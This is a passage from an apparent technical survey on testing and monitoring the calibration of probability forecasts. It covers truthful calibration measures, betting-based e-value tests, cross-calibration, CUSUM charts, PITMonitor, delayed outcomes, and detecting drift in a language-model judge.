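Hartline and colleagues removed this gain for forecasts made before any outcome is known. Their *averaged two-bin calibration error* splits the forecasts at a random threshold between 0 and 1. It squares the total error on each side, adds the squares, divides by T² for T forecasts, and averages over all thresholds. The variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the forecaster sorts them into bins, so pooling no longer helps. The expected score is

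(the score if each outcome were replaced by its true probability) + (1/T²) Σ p_t(1 − p_t),

where p_t is the true probability. The forecaster can't change the second term, and honesty makes the first term zero. In the base-rate example, the honest forecaster now scores better than the constant 50%, but only by about 4%. The three-question hedger also defeats this measure, scoring zero by using earlier outcomes.

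*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) examines U-calibration, which takes the worst case over all proper scoring rules. Each of these rules, such as the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts on its own, but U-calibration does not.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure for forecasts made one after another can be perfectly truthful if it also separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts on long records. Suppose ten fair coin tosses come before ten certain events. One time in 1,024, every toss comes up tails, which leaves the honest forecaster with ten 50% forecasts and no heads. Continuing to say 50% for the ten certain events would make the record look perfectly calibrated. A measure that ignores the order of the forecasts and scores calibrated-looking records better than miscalibrated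 ones will therefore score this lie better than honesty. For other measures, the proof turns a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one step by step and finds a step where lying must score better than honesty.

The unavoidable gain is tiny because it comes from such rare histories. Gokul and colleagues also construct a measure that almost eliminates it. They subtract a tolerance from the average smooth calibration error, count any negative result as zero, and add the Brier score with a small weight. If the tolerance covers nearly all chance errors, an honest forecaster has almost nothing to gain by cancelling them. With a tolerance of T^(−1/4), or 3.2 points for a million forecasts, the honest forecaster's score is within two parts in ten million of the best possible score, according to their formula for long records. But 3.2 points is about 14 times the stitched bound for the average error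 of a whole record, so a tester who discourages hedging this way has to accept more real miscalibration.

### Errors too small to be honest

The law of the iterated logarithm can also help detect hedgers. If V_t grows without limit, a perfect forecaster's cumulative error keeps returning close to the law's curve, so it has probability zero of staying below half the curve forever. Miyabe and Takemura (2012), in *The law of the iterated logarithm in game-theoretic probability*, cite a theorem of Shafer and Vovk that provides a winning bet against errors this small as well as against large ones.

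Vovk's algorithm produces errors of this kind by picking each forecast so that past errors on similar forecasts roughly cancel. With one standard definition of similarity, the cumulative error never exceeds 1.16√V_t, whatever the outcomes are. A perfect forecaster will eventually exceed that limit with probability 1. Vovk calls this the "puzzle of the iterated logarithm", because the true probabilities are surely more useful than the algorithm's but look worse calibrated.

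To bet against a suspiciously small error, Sceptic can assume that the forecaster is about to cancel it. If S_{t−1} is positive, recent events have been more frequent than forecast, so Sceptic sells tickets in proportion to S_{t−1}. If it is negative, Sceptic buys. The total profit on this bet is proportional to

½ × (the sum of the squared errors − S_t²).

When every forecast is 50%, the sum of the squared errors is exactly V_t. Suppose Sceptic starts with 1 unit after 100 tosses, when V_t is 25 and the cumulative error S_t is zero. Sceptic can size the bets to hold (V_t − S_t²)/25, which falls to zero when |S_t| reaches √V_t. If the forecaster keeps S_t close to zero, Sceptic's wealth reaches 20 after about 2,000 tosses and 100 after about 10,000.

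This evidence grows in proportion to the length of the record, whereas evidence of a constant bias grows exponentially. Against someone who says 50% when the truth is 45%, an informed bettor would typically hold about e^50 units after 10,000 forecasts. The reverse test is also weaker when the hedger allows a larger error. A perfect forecaster of coin tosses has roughly a 3% chance of staying within Vovk's limit from the 100th toss to the 10,000th. About a quarter of perfect forecasters would stay inside the law's curve from the 100th toss to the billionth, so a record that never reaches the curve is hardly suspicious. A small error at a single check is also weak evidence, because |Z| is below 0.1 in 8% of perfect records.

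The reverse test can show that the probabilities are wrong, but the tester needs other evidence to explain why. Even after a convincing rejection, the forecaster may not be hedging. If rain falls every other day, a forecaster who misses the pattern and always says 50% will have a cumulative error that never exceeds ½.

### Scores, rivals and secret slices

The Brier score, where lower is better, penalises both the forecaster who hedges and the one who misses the pattern. In the three-question example, hedging doubles the score. When rainy and dry days alternate, a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 and a forecaster who knows the pattern scores zero, although both are calibrated. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise with the Brier score because it rewards resolution as well as calibration.

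A proper score restores the incentive to be honest, but it may not detect a small lie. Saying 52% instead of 50% for 1,750 of 10,000 tosses raises the expected Brier score by only 0.00007. The score also has no natural pass mark. Foster and Vohra note that to set one, a tester would have to know in advance how unpredictable the events are. A proper score is therefore better suited to comparing forecasters than to judging a single forecaster.

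Foster and Hart also show that anyone can improve on a miscalibrated forecaster without knowing the subject, by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened the earlier times the forecaster gave that same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. On a long record, this "calibeating" lowers the Brier score by about the original calibration score. The improved forecasts still depend on the original forecaster's ability to sort the days, so a better score doesn't by itself show who has the expertise.

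With two forecasters, a tester can also use their disagreements. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster separately on every combination of forecasts. If one forecaster says 40% whenever the other says 30%, the frequency of events can't match both. If 30% is right, a bettor who uses that forecast to bet at the odds implied by 40% will need about 139 such disagreements on average to multiply their wealth by 20.

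A forecaster who knows the true probabilities (a true expert) passes this test with probability 1, whatever the others do. When a true expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a topologically small set of possible true distributions, though such a set need not be improbable. When no true expert takes part, a stricter version of the test stops two ignorant forecasters from both passing, with the same kind of exception. However, the stricter version can also fail a true expert whose probabilities lie close to the edge of a bin.

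Cross-calibration therefore restores a test's ability to expose ignorant forecasters, provided that one of the forecasters being compared knows the true probabilities and they disagree often enough. Feinberg and Stewart assume that forecasters randomise independently, because colluding forecasters could act as one and pass together. Similar models could have the same effect without colluding. For example, the language models that forecast the 2026 World Cup agreed so closely that comparing their forecasts would rarely have exposed their errors.

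A forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities can still usually pass when the tester picks a slice secretly from a known list. Suppose the tester publishes 100 slices, secretly draws one, and rejects the forecaster if a bettor on that slice reaches 20. The forecaster can imagine a bettor on every slice, each of whom stops at 20, and choose forecasts that limit their average wealth. Vovk and Shafer's method keeps the expected average at barely more than 1, so on average at most about 5% of the bettors reach 20, and the secret draw catches the forecaster at most about 5% of the time. Foster and Vohra make the same point more generally, since a random choice among known tests is itself a known test.

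Secrecy does help if the forecaster can't list the possible slices, or can't tell when a slice applies. For instance, a tester might select questions by a feature the forecaster never sees. The minimax defence then fails because the forecaster doesn't know which bet to defend against. But an honest forecaster who lacks the same information can also fail, so the test measures the forecaster's knowledge as well as honesty.

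## Monitoring the calibration of a deployed model

A deployed model, such as one that estimates the risk of an operation or detects vehicles in camera images, usually doesn't adjust its forecasts to pass a calibration test. The tester instead has to deal with a model that was never exactly calibrated and may become less so after launch, and with many outcomes that arrive late or together.

### Choosing a margin

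The deviation allowed for a perfect forecaster shrinks towards zero as the record grows. Suppose a model makes one forecast a second, always near 50% and always 0.3 percentage points too high. It will cross the normal mixture's line after about 390,000 forecasts, or four and a half days. Few people would withdraw a model over such a small bias, but a test of exact calibration will eventually reject every real model. The tester therefore has to choose a margin ε, the largest acceptable bias.

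Sceptic can test "bias at most ε" by betting at slightly worse odds. To catch a model that overstates its probabilities, Sceptic places a bet that multiplies wealth by

1 + λ_t(p_t − ε − Y_t), with λ_t between 0 and 1/(1 − p_t + ε).

If the true probability is q_t, this factor has an expected value of 1 + λ_t(p_t − ε − q_t), which is at most 1 as long as q_t is no more than ε below p_t. Ville's inequality then limits the lifetime false-alarm rate to α for every model within the margin. To catch understated probabilities, Sceptic uses 1 + λ_t(Y_t − p_t − ε). To catch both overstated and understated probabilities, Sceptic puts half the starting capital on each test.

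Sceptic bets as if the model had stated the nearest acceptable probability. If the model says 80%, the truth is 75% and the margin is 2 points, an informed Sceptic bets on 75% at the odds for 78%. Reaching a wealth of 20 then takes about 1,180 forecasts, compared with 406 without a margin. With a margin of 4 points it takes about 11,000, because only one point of the bias lies outside the margin.

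A tester who wants to tolerate a small bias can add a margin ε to the bound based on t. With ε set to 2 points, the normal mixture from the earlier table allows an average error of 6.8 points after 1,000 forecasts, 3.6 after 10,000 and 2.2 after a million. This test limits only the average bias, so a model that is 5 points too high in summer and 5 too low in winter may pass. The confidence sequence can also support passing a model, because if the average error stays near zero, the whole interval lies within ±2 points after about 6,400 forecasts.

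A fixed margin in percentage points is too generous for confident forecasts. With a 2-point margin, forecasts of 1% pass even if the events happen three times as often as stated. The tester can instead set the margin on the odds. A 10% margin on the odds allows an error of about 2.4 percentage points at 50% but only about 0.1 points at 99%.

The tester also needs a margin if the standard is an estimate. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitored the quality scores of a language-model product against averages from earlier data. The scores ran from 0 to 1, and Li counted a fall as evidence only if it exceeded 0.05, to allow for errors in those averages.

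### Outcomes that arrive late

When a model forecasts one day ahead each day, Sceptic learns each outcome before placing the next bet. When it forecasts a month ahead each day, about 30 bets are open at any time. Each bet has an expected factor of 1 when Sceptic places it, but the product of the factors can have an expected value above 1 if the outcomes are correlated.

Arnold and colleagues solve this by dividing the record into h sequences, where h is the number of steps from forecast to outcome. For monthly forecasts a year ahead, one sequence contains every January forecast, another every February forecast, and so on. Within each sequence, each outcome is known before the next forecast is made. Sceptic starts with 1 unit in each sequence and averages the twelve amounts.

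The average is a valid e-value at any date fixed in advance, but the tester can't reject as soon as it reaches 20. After deciding to stop, the tester must wait for the h − 1 outstanding outcomes and include them, which takes eleven months in this example. To reject immediately, the tester can average the highest wealth each sequence has reached and compare that average with e × log(h)/α, where e is 2.718. For h = 12 and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 135.

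A Bonferroni correction is often better here. It rejects when any one sequence reaches 12/0.05 = 240, whereas the rule for averaged maxima would require a single sequence to reach about 1,620 if the others contributed almost nothing. The averaged rule rejects first only if at least seven of the twelve sequences grow large.

Another method values every open bet at its worst possible result. This makes the total safe to check at any time, but Grob and colleagues warn that the method can be very conservative. If one open bet could lose everything, the wealth counts as zero until that bet is settled.

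Splitting the record also leaves little data in each sequence. Grob and colleagues had at most 175 monthly forecasts for the euro area, so a year-ahead test has 14 or 15 per sequence. They recommend a warm-up of ten outcomes for stable estimates, which leaves four or five to bet on. This could easily explain why their e-values stayed flat for some year-ahead forecasts that the classical test rejected.

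If the tester runs several tests on outcomes that arrive late, the correction for the number of tests is multiplied by the correction for the lag. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) gives the threshold as the number of tests times e × log(h)/α, where h is the lag in steps and α is the significance level. With seven tests and a lag of five steps, the tester would need a wealth of about 610 to reject calibration at the 5% level.

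Some questions resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose a model gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by the end of the year, and about 30 do happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about 15 questions have resolved as "yes" and none as "no". A tester who scores questions as they resolve would find that 100% of the events forecast at 30% had happened. The tester should score each question at its deadline, even if the answer is known earlier.

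### Questions settled by one event

If a thousand users ask the same model who will win an election, the model makes a thousand forecasts of a single outcome. Treating these forecasts as separate rounds can invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose ten forecasts of 50% depend on one fair coin toss, and Sceptic buys one ticket per unit of wealth on each. If the coin lands heads, Sceptic's wealth grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A perfect forecaster would therefore have a 50% chance of failing a test with a threshold of 20.

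Sceptic can instead divide the stake among the ten forecasts and average the ten factors. The average is 1.5 or 0.5, with an expected value of 1. An average of e-values is an e-value, so this works however closely the outcomes are related. A tester can group all questions that were open at the same time and might share a cause into one round. This reduces the test's power if the outcomes were independent, but the tester doesn't have to estimate a correlation.

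The same problem affects tolerances, as it did for the 8,736 World Cup forecasts that covered only 104 matches.

### Repeated forecasts of the same event

A model may also update its forecast of one event every day until the outcome is known. For a perfect forecaster, today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's, so the forecasts form a martingale. A model that reacts too slowly breaks this rule. Suppose it always moves halfway from its last forecast to the right one. If its forecast was 50% yesterday and is 60% today, the right forecast today is 70%, and its forecast tomorrow will be 65% on average.

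*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* provides a test for forecasts of a whole distribution. For each forecast except the last, the tester draws a random value from the next forecast and calculates the current forecast's probability of a value at or below it. For the last forecast, the tester uses the real outcome instead of a random draw. If the sequence is calibrated, these probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the tester can apply any standard test of uniformity. The tester must fix the sample size in advance.

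This can catch faults that the average forecast doesn't show. In one of the paper's examples, a quantity is the sum of random steps with a standard deviation of 1, but a forecaster believes it is 2. The centre of each forecast is correct, so a check on revisions of the centre finds nothing, but the test numbers are not evenly distributed. In another, every pair of neighbouring forecasts passes, and you find the error only by comparing the first forecast with the third.

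The paper mentions no way to test the martingale property for a plain sequence of numbers without further assumptions, but probabilities can be tested by betting. Sceptic buys λ tickets per unit of wealth at today's forecast and sells them at tomorrow's, which multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(p_{i+1} − p_i). Because the forecasts stay between 0 and 1, Sceptic can limit λ so that wealth never becomes negative, and Ville's inequality then applies. Against the slow model, Sceptic buys after every rise and sells after every fall.

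Both methods mainly check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. If a model updates its forecast 100 times, 99 of the comparisons don't involve the outcome. The paper points out that a consistent sequence of forecasts for one quantity would probably still pass if the tester compared it with the outcome of an unrelated quantity. So a tester also needs to compare forecasts directly with outcomes, perhaps using one forecast per event. The paper contains no test on real forecasts.

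### How many false alarms to accept

The guarantees so far limit the probability that a calibrated model ever triggers a false alarm. This suits a tester who would withdraw a model after an alarm or has to defend the decision in public. But a team that can investigate an alarm in an hour may accept one false alarm a year in exchange for faster detection. Such a team can set a target for the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm, as factories have long done.

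The time until a false alarm varies widely around its average. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the average run length is 200 steps, but half of the false alarms come within 138 steps and one in ten within 21. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) uses a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 per step in its main example. For a model that answers once a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every 28 hours on average.

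The tester also has to divide the false alarm budget among models. With a lifetime budget of 5% for ten models, each model's wealth must reach 200 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. If the tester sets an average run length for each model instead, the false alarms add up across models. If 1,000 models each make one forecast an hour, and each has an average run length of 100,000 hours (more than eleven years), the team will see a false alarm about every four days.

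Restarting the monitor also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester restarts it after every model update and allows a 5% false-alarm probability each time, a model that is always calibrated has more than an even chance of at least one false alarm after 14 starts. To keep the total probability at 5%, the tester can allow the nth start a false-alarm probability of 0.05/(n(n + 1)). The wealth thresholds are then 40 for the first start, 120 for the second, 240 for the third and 2,200 for the tenth. The tenth start needs roughly twice as much evidence as the first, measured by the logarithm of wealth.

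### Detecting a change after a long clean record

A long record of good calibration can delay the detection of a new bias. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for 100,000 forecasts near 50%, and then begins to overstate every probability by 5 points. At this stage, the stitched bound at α = 0.05 allows a cumulative error of about 725 events, which the new bias would take about 14,500 more forecasts to produce. The average error over the whole record would then be only 0.63 points. If the tester had started a new record when the bias began, about 1,700 forecasts would have been enough to detect it.

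The figure of 14,500 applies if the cumulative error was zero when the bias began. Chance typically puts that error about 158 events above or below zero, so detection comes about 3,200 forecasts earlier or later.

The tester doesn't know when to start a new record, but can spread the capital over all possible starting times. Let e_t be the factor by which Sceptic's bet at step t multiplies wealth. If a share w_t of the capital starts betting at step t, the total wealth in play follows the rule

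M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + w_t).

With w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), the shares add up to 1, so a threshold of 20 keeps the lifetime false-alarm rate at 5%. The bettor that starts at step 100,001 has a share of about one ten-billionth and must multiply it by 2 × 10¹¹ to reach the threshold on its own. This takes about 5,200 forecasts with a bet of the right size.

An *e-detector* adds a full unit of capital at every step (w_t = 1) instead of a shrinking share. For a perfect forecaster, the total then grows by an average of 1 per step, so if the tester raises an alarm when it reaches 100,000, the average run length is at least 100,000 steps. Because the tester keeps adding capital without limit, the number of false alarms over an endless stream is also unlimited.

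A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps only one bettor, who starts again with 1 unit whenever wealth falls below 1. Its usual form uses logarithms:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + log e_t).

The chart's wealth never exceeds that of the corresponding e-detector, so a threshold of 100,000 also guarantees an average run length of at least 100,000 for the chart. That threshold is stricter than necessary. In the 5-point example, a threshold of about 500 gives the same average run length under a normal approximation, and the chart then detects the bias after about 1,050 forecasts on average.

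| Forecasts needed to detect a new 5-point bias near 50% | No clean record before it | 1,000 clean forecasts | 100,000 clean forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitched bound | 1,700 | 2,400 | 14,500 |
| Normal mixture tuned for 1,000 | 920 | 1,600 | 12,000 |
| Mixture over starting times | 740 | 3,400 | 5,200 |
| CUSUM, average run length 100,000 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

The first three methods have a lifetime false-alarm rate of 5%. The CUSUM chart has about a 63% chance of a false alarm during the 100,000 clean forecasts alone. The last two rows assume that the bettor knows the size and direction of the bias, which real monitors have to guess or learn. After 1,000 clean forecasts, the mixture over starting times detects the bias more slowly than the methods that use the whole record, because most of its capital has already gone to earlier starting times.

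### A CUSUM chart for calibration

To measure how long a monitor takes to detect a change, a researcher has to know when the change happened. Studies of monitors therefore use simulated streams, or real data with a change that the researchers added. Before the change, calibration in these streams is steadier than in most real streams, where it may vary with the season or the mix of users.

Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM chart that needs only the forecasts and outcomes. It bets on a rival forecast

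g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

where δ multiplies the odds and γ stretches or shrinks the forecasts on the log-odds scale. With δ = 1/2, a forecast of 80% becomes 67%. With γ = 1/2, 80% also becomes 67%, but 20% becomes 33%, which corrects an overconfident model. The tester chooses δ and γ beforehand, according to the fault that matters most.

The chart's alarm limit changes at every step. The tester simulates thousands of outcomes from the current forecasts, discards simulated records that have already raised an alarm, and sets the limit so that a fixed share of the rest exceeds it. The limit therefore adjusts to how confident the forecasts are, and the tester doesn't need a formula for it.

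Franck and colleagues tested the chart on forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 10,000 simulated sets of outcomes for each setting. The intended average run length was 200 steps, and the simulated averages were between 205 and 234. When they doubled or halved δ or γ, the chart took an average of 28 to 43 steps to detect the fault with one outcome per step, and 16 to 20 with three. But these faults were large (doubling the odds makes a correct forecast of 50% wrong by 17 points), and each chart was set to detect exactly the fault that was present.

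Their main example used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, and a neural network that estimated the probability that an image showed a vehicle instead of an animal. The raw probabilities were far too close to 0 or 1, so they corrected these before monitoring. In one experiment, they left birds and planes out of the training and correction data. The first 3,500 images monitored had no birds or planes, but half of the images after that did, and the chart raised an alarm 33 images after the change. In a comparison experiment with no new kinds of image, it raised no alarm in 7,500 images.

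This shows that new subject matter can spoil calibration quickly, but the experiment used a single stream with an abrupt change. Franck and colleagues expect slower detection if new kinds of image appear only occasionally. The choice of rival forecast also mattered. Two of the four charts they tried on this stream missed the change because they were set to detect faults in the wrong direction. The comparison experiment raised no alarm, but this is weak evidence about false alarms, because at a rate of one in 100,000 per step, a calibrated model would have about a 93% chance of getting through 7,500 steps without an alarm.

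### Testing for stability instead of calibration

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, a monitor based on probability integral transforms (PITs). Calibrated forecasts have uniform PITs, but PITMonitor only tests whether the distribution of PITs stays the same. It ranks each new PIT among all the earlier ones. If the distribution hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely, and a bettor who learns from earlier ranks can't expect to profit. PITMonitor divides the bettor's capital among starting times t with weights 1/(t(t + 1)).

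A test that looks only for changes in a model's probability integral transforms (PITs) will pass a model that consistently assigns a probability of 90% to events that happen 60% of the time. It can also raise an alarm when a model suddenly becomes better calibrated. If a model is miscalibrated, a change in the questions may be enough to raise an alarm. For example, if a model is overconfident about sport but not about politics, its PITs change when users ask more about sport, although its calibration on each subject stays the same.

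Farran compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from the river software library, all at their default settings. The data came from FriedmanDrift, a generator of artificial regression problems. A neural network trained on 10,000 examples forecast 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before the change and 2,500 after it. The strongest competitor was ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent data and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part.

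| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms before the change | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Average delay, abrupt change | 77 outcomes | 27 outcomes |
| Average delay, gradual change | 189 outcomes | 27 outcomes |
| Average delay, local change that spreads | 1,919 outcomes | 115 outcomes |

Both monitors detected the change in every stream where they hadn't already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was therefore better in every respect on this benchmark. The other six detectors all raised false alarms on more than 5% of the streams, with rates of 6.0% for HDDM_A, 9.2% for DDM and above 90% for the remaining four.

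PITMonitor's advantage is its guarantee that the lifetime false-alarm rate can't exceed 5% if the PITs are independent and identically distributed before the change. ADWIN's 0.9% false-alarm rate applies to 2,500 outcomes of one artificial problem, and its false alarms can keep accumulating on a longer stream. The benchmark has no long streams, so it doesn't measure how much that matters in practice. It also doesn't measure how often PITMonitor would raise an alarm on a real stream with seasonal variation, because its data were designed to be stationary before the change.

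PITMonitor also has trouble detecting changes that come late. The bettor has learned from a long clean history and needs time to adapt, while the new PITs gradually join the record that later ones are ranked against. Farran warns that the evidence may fade before wealth reaches the threshold, and suggests resetting the bettor's estimates periodically.

After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change began. The average error was 1.2 outcomes for abrupt changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For changes that spread in stages it was 1,839, because the method tends to pick the strongest stage instead of the first.

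### When the source of the outcomes changes

Many language-model products use another language model to judge whether an answer was good. If the judge's provider updates it, the monitor may report a fault in a product that hasn't changed. Li studied this problem with quality scores rather than stated probabilities, but a calibration monitor has the same weakness if a model supplies the outcomes.

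Li solved this by keeping 200 items with fixed human scores and having the judge rescore one of them after every five new items. A change in the product can't affect scores on these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed. A bettor tests for a change in the judge separately from the main monitor.

Li ran the monitors on streams of 1,200 items drawn from a dataset of assistant answers or a dataset of summaries, with 60 streams per condition. A common practice is to apply a z-test to a rolling window after every new score. On streams where nothing changed, this test at the 5% level raised false alarms in 75% of the assistant-answer streams and 67% of the summary streams. The betting test raised them in about 3% of such streams for both datasets, below its intended limit of 10%.

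With 60 streams, the true rate behind that 3% could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 11.5%, but the difference from the z-test is far too large to be chance. But the betting test was slower to detect a change. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the median delay on the first dataset was 498 items for the betting test and 130 for the z-test, though 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms came before the change.

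The fixed items must also supply evidence faster than the main monitor does. Li simulated a much harsher judge by lowering its scores by 0.25 and adding random noise. With 200 fixed items and one check every five items, the method never attributed the alarm to the product on the first dataset. With 50 fixed items and one check every twenty, it did so in 48 of 60 streams, because the main monitor raised its alarm long before the slower check on the judge did.

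The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash was a real change of judge, but the harsher judge and the streams were artificial. Li drew the items at random and made each change at item 300, so the study can't show how often judges change in practice, or how well the method works when the product and its users are also changing gradually.

### What an alarm establishes

The probability that an alarm at the 5% level is false can be much higher than 5%. Suppose a company monitors 100 models, ten of them are faulty, and the monitor eventually detects all ten. If each calibrated model has a 5% lifetime chance of a false alarm, four or five of the other 90 will also raise an alarm, so about a third of the alarms will be false. A wealth of 10,000 is much stronger evidence of a fault than a wealth of 20, so a tester should report the wealth as well as the alarm.

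Even a correct alarm doesn't show that the fault is still present. In the earlier example of the wind forecasts from Schwerin, the evidence against the forecasts fell sharply after the bias changed direction. Allen and colleagues warn that a falling e-value can mean either that the forecasts are now calibrated or that the type of fault has changed. To find out how well calibrated the model is now, a tester needs a confidence sequence that starts from a recent date.

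The tester has to look elsewhere for the cause. Franck and colleagues suggest checking whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it, whether conditions such as weather or season differ from those in the training data, and whether new kinds of object have appeared. They advise against simply recalibrating and carrying on. Sometimes people change the outcomes by acting on the forecasts. If surgeons take extra care with patients whom the model rates as high-risk, fewer of those patients will die than the model forecast.

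Recalibrating from the record that triggered the alarm is also risky because that record tends to exaggerate the fault. The alarm went off when the error was unusually large. If a perfect model crosses the stitched bound by chance after 1,000 forecasts near 50%, its record shows a bias of at least 6.5 percentage points, and correcting for that bias would make its correct probabilities wrong by the same amount. It is safer to estimate the correction from outcomes that arrive after the alarm, then start a new test on later outcomes with its own share of the false-alarm budget.
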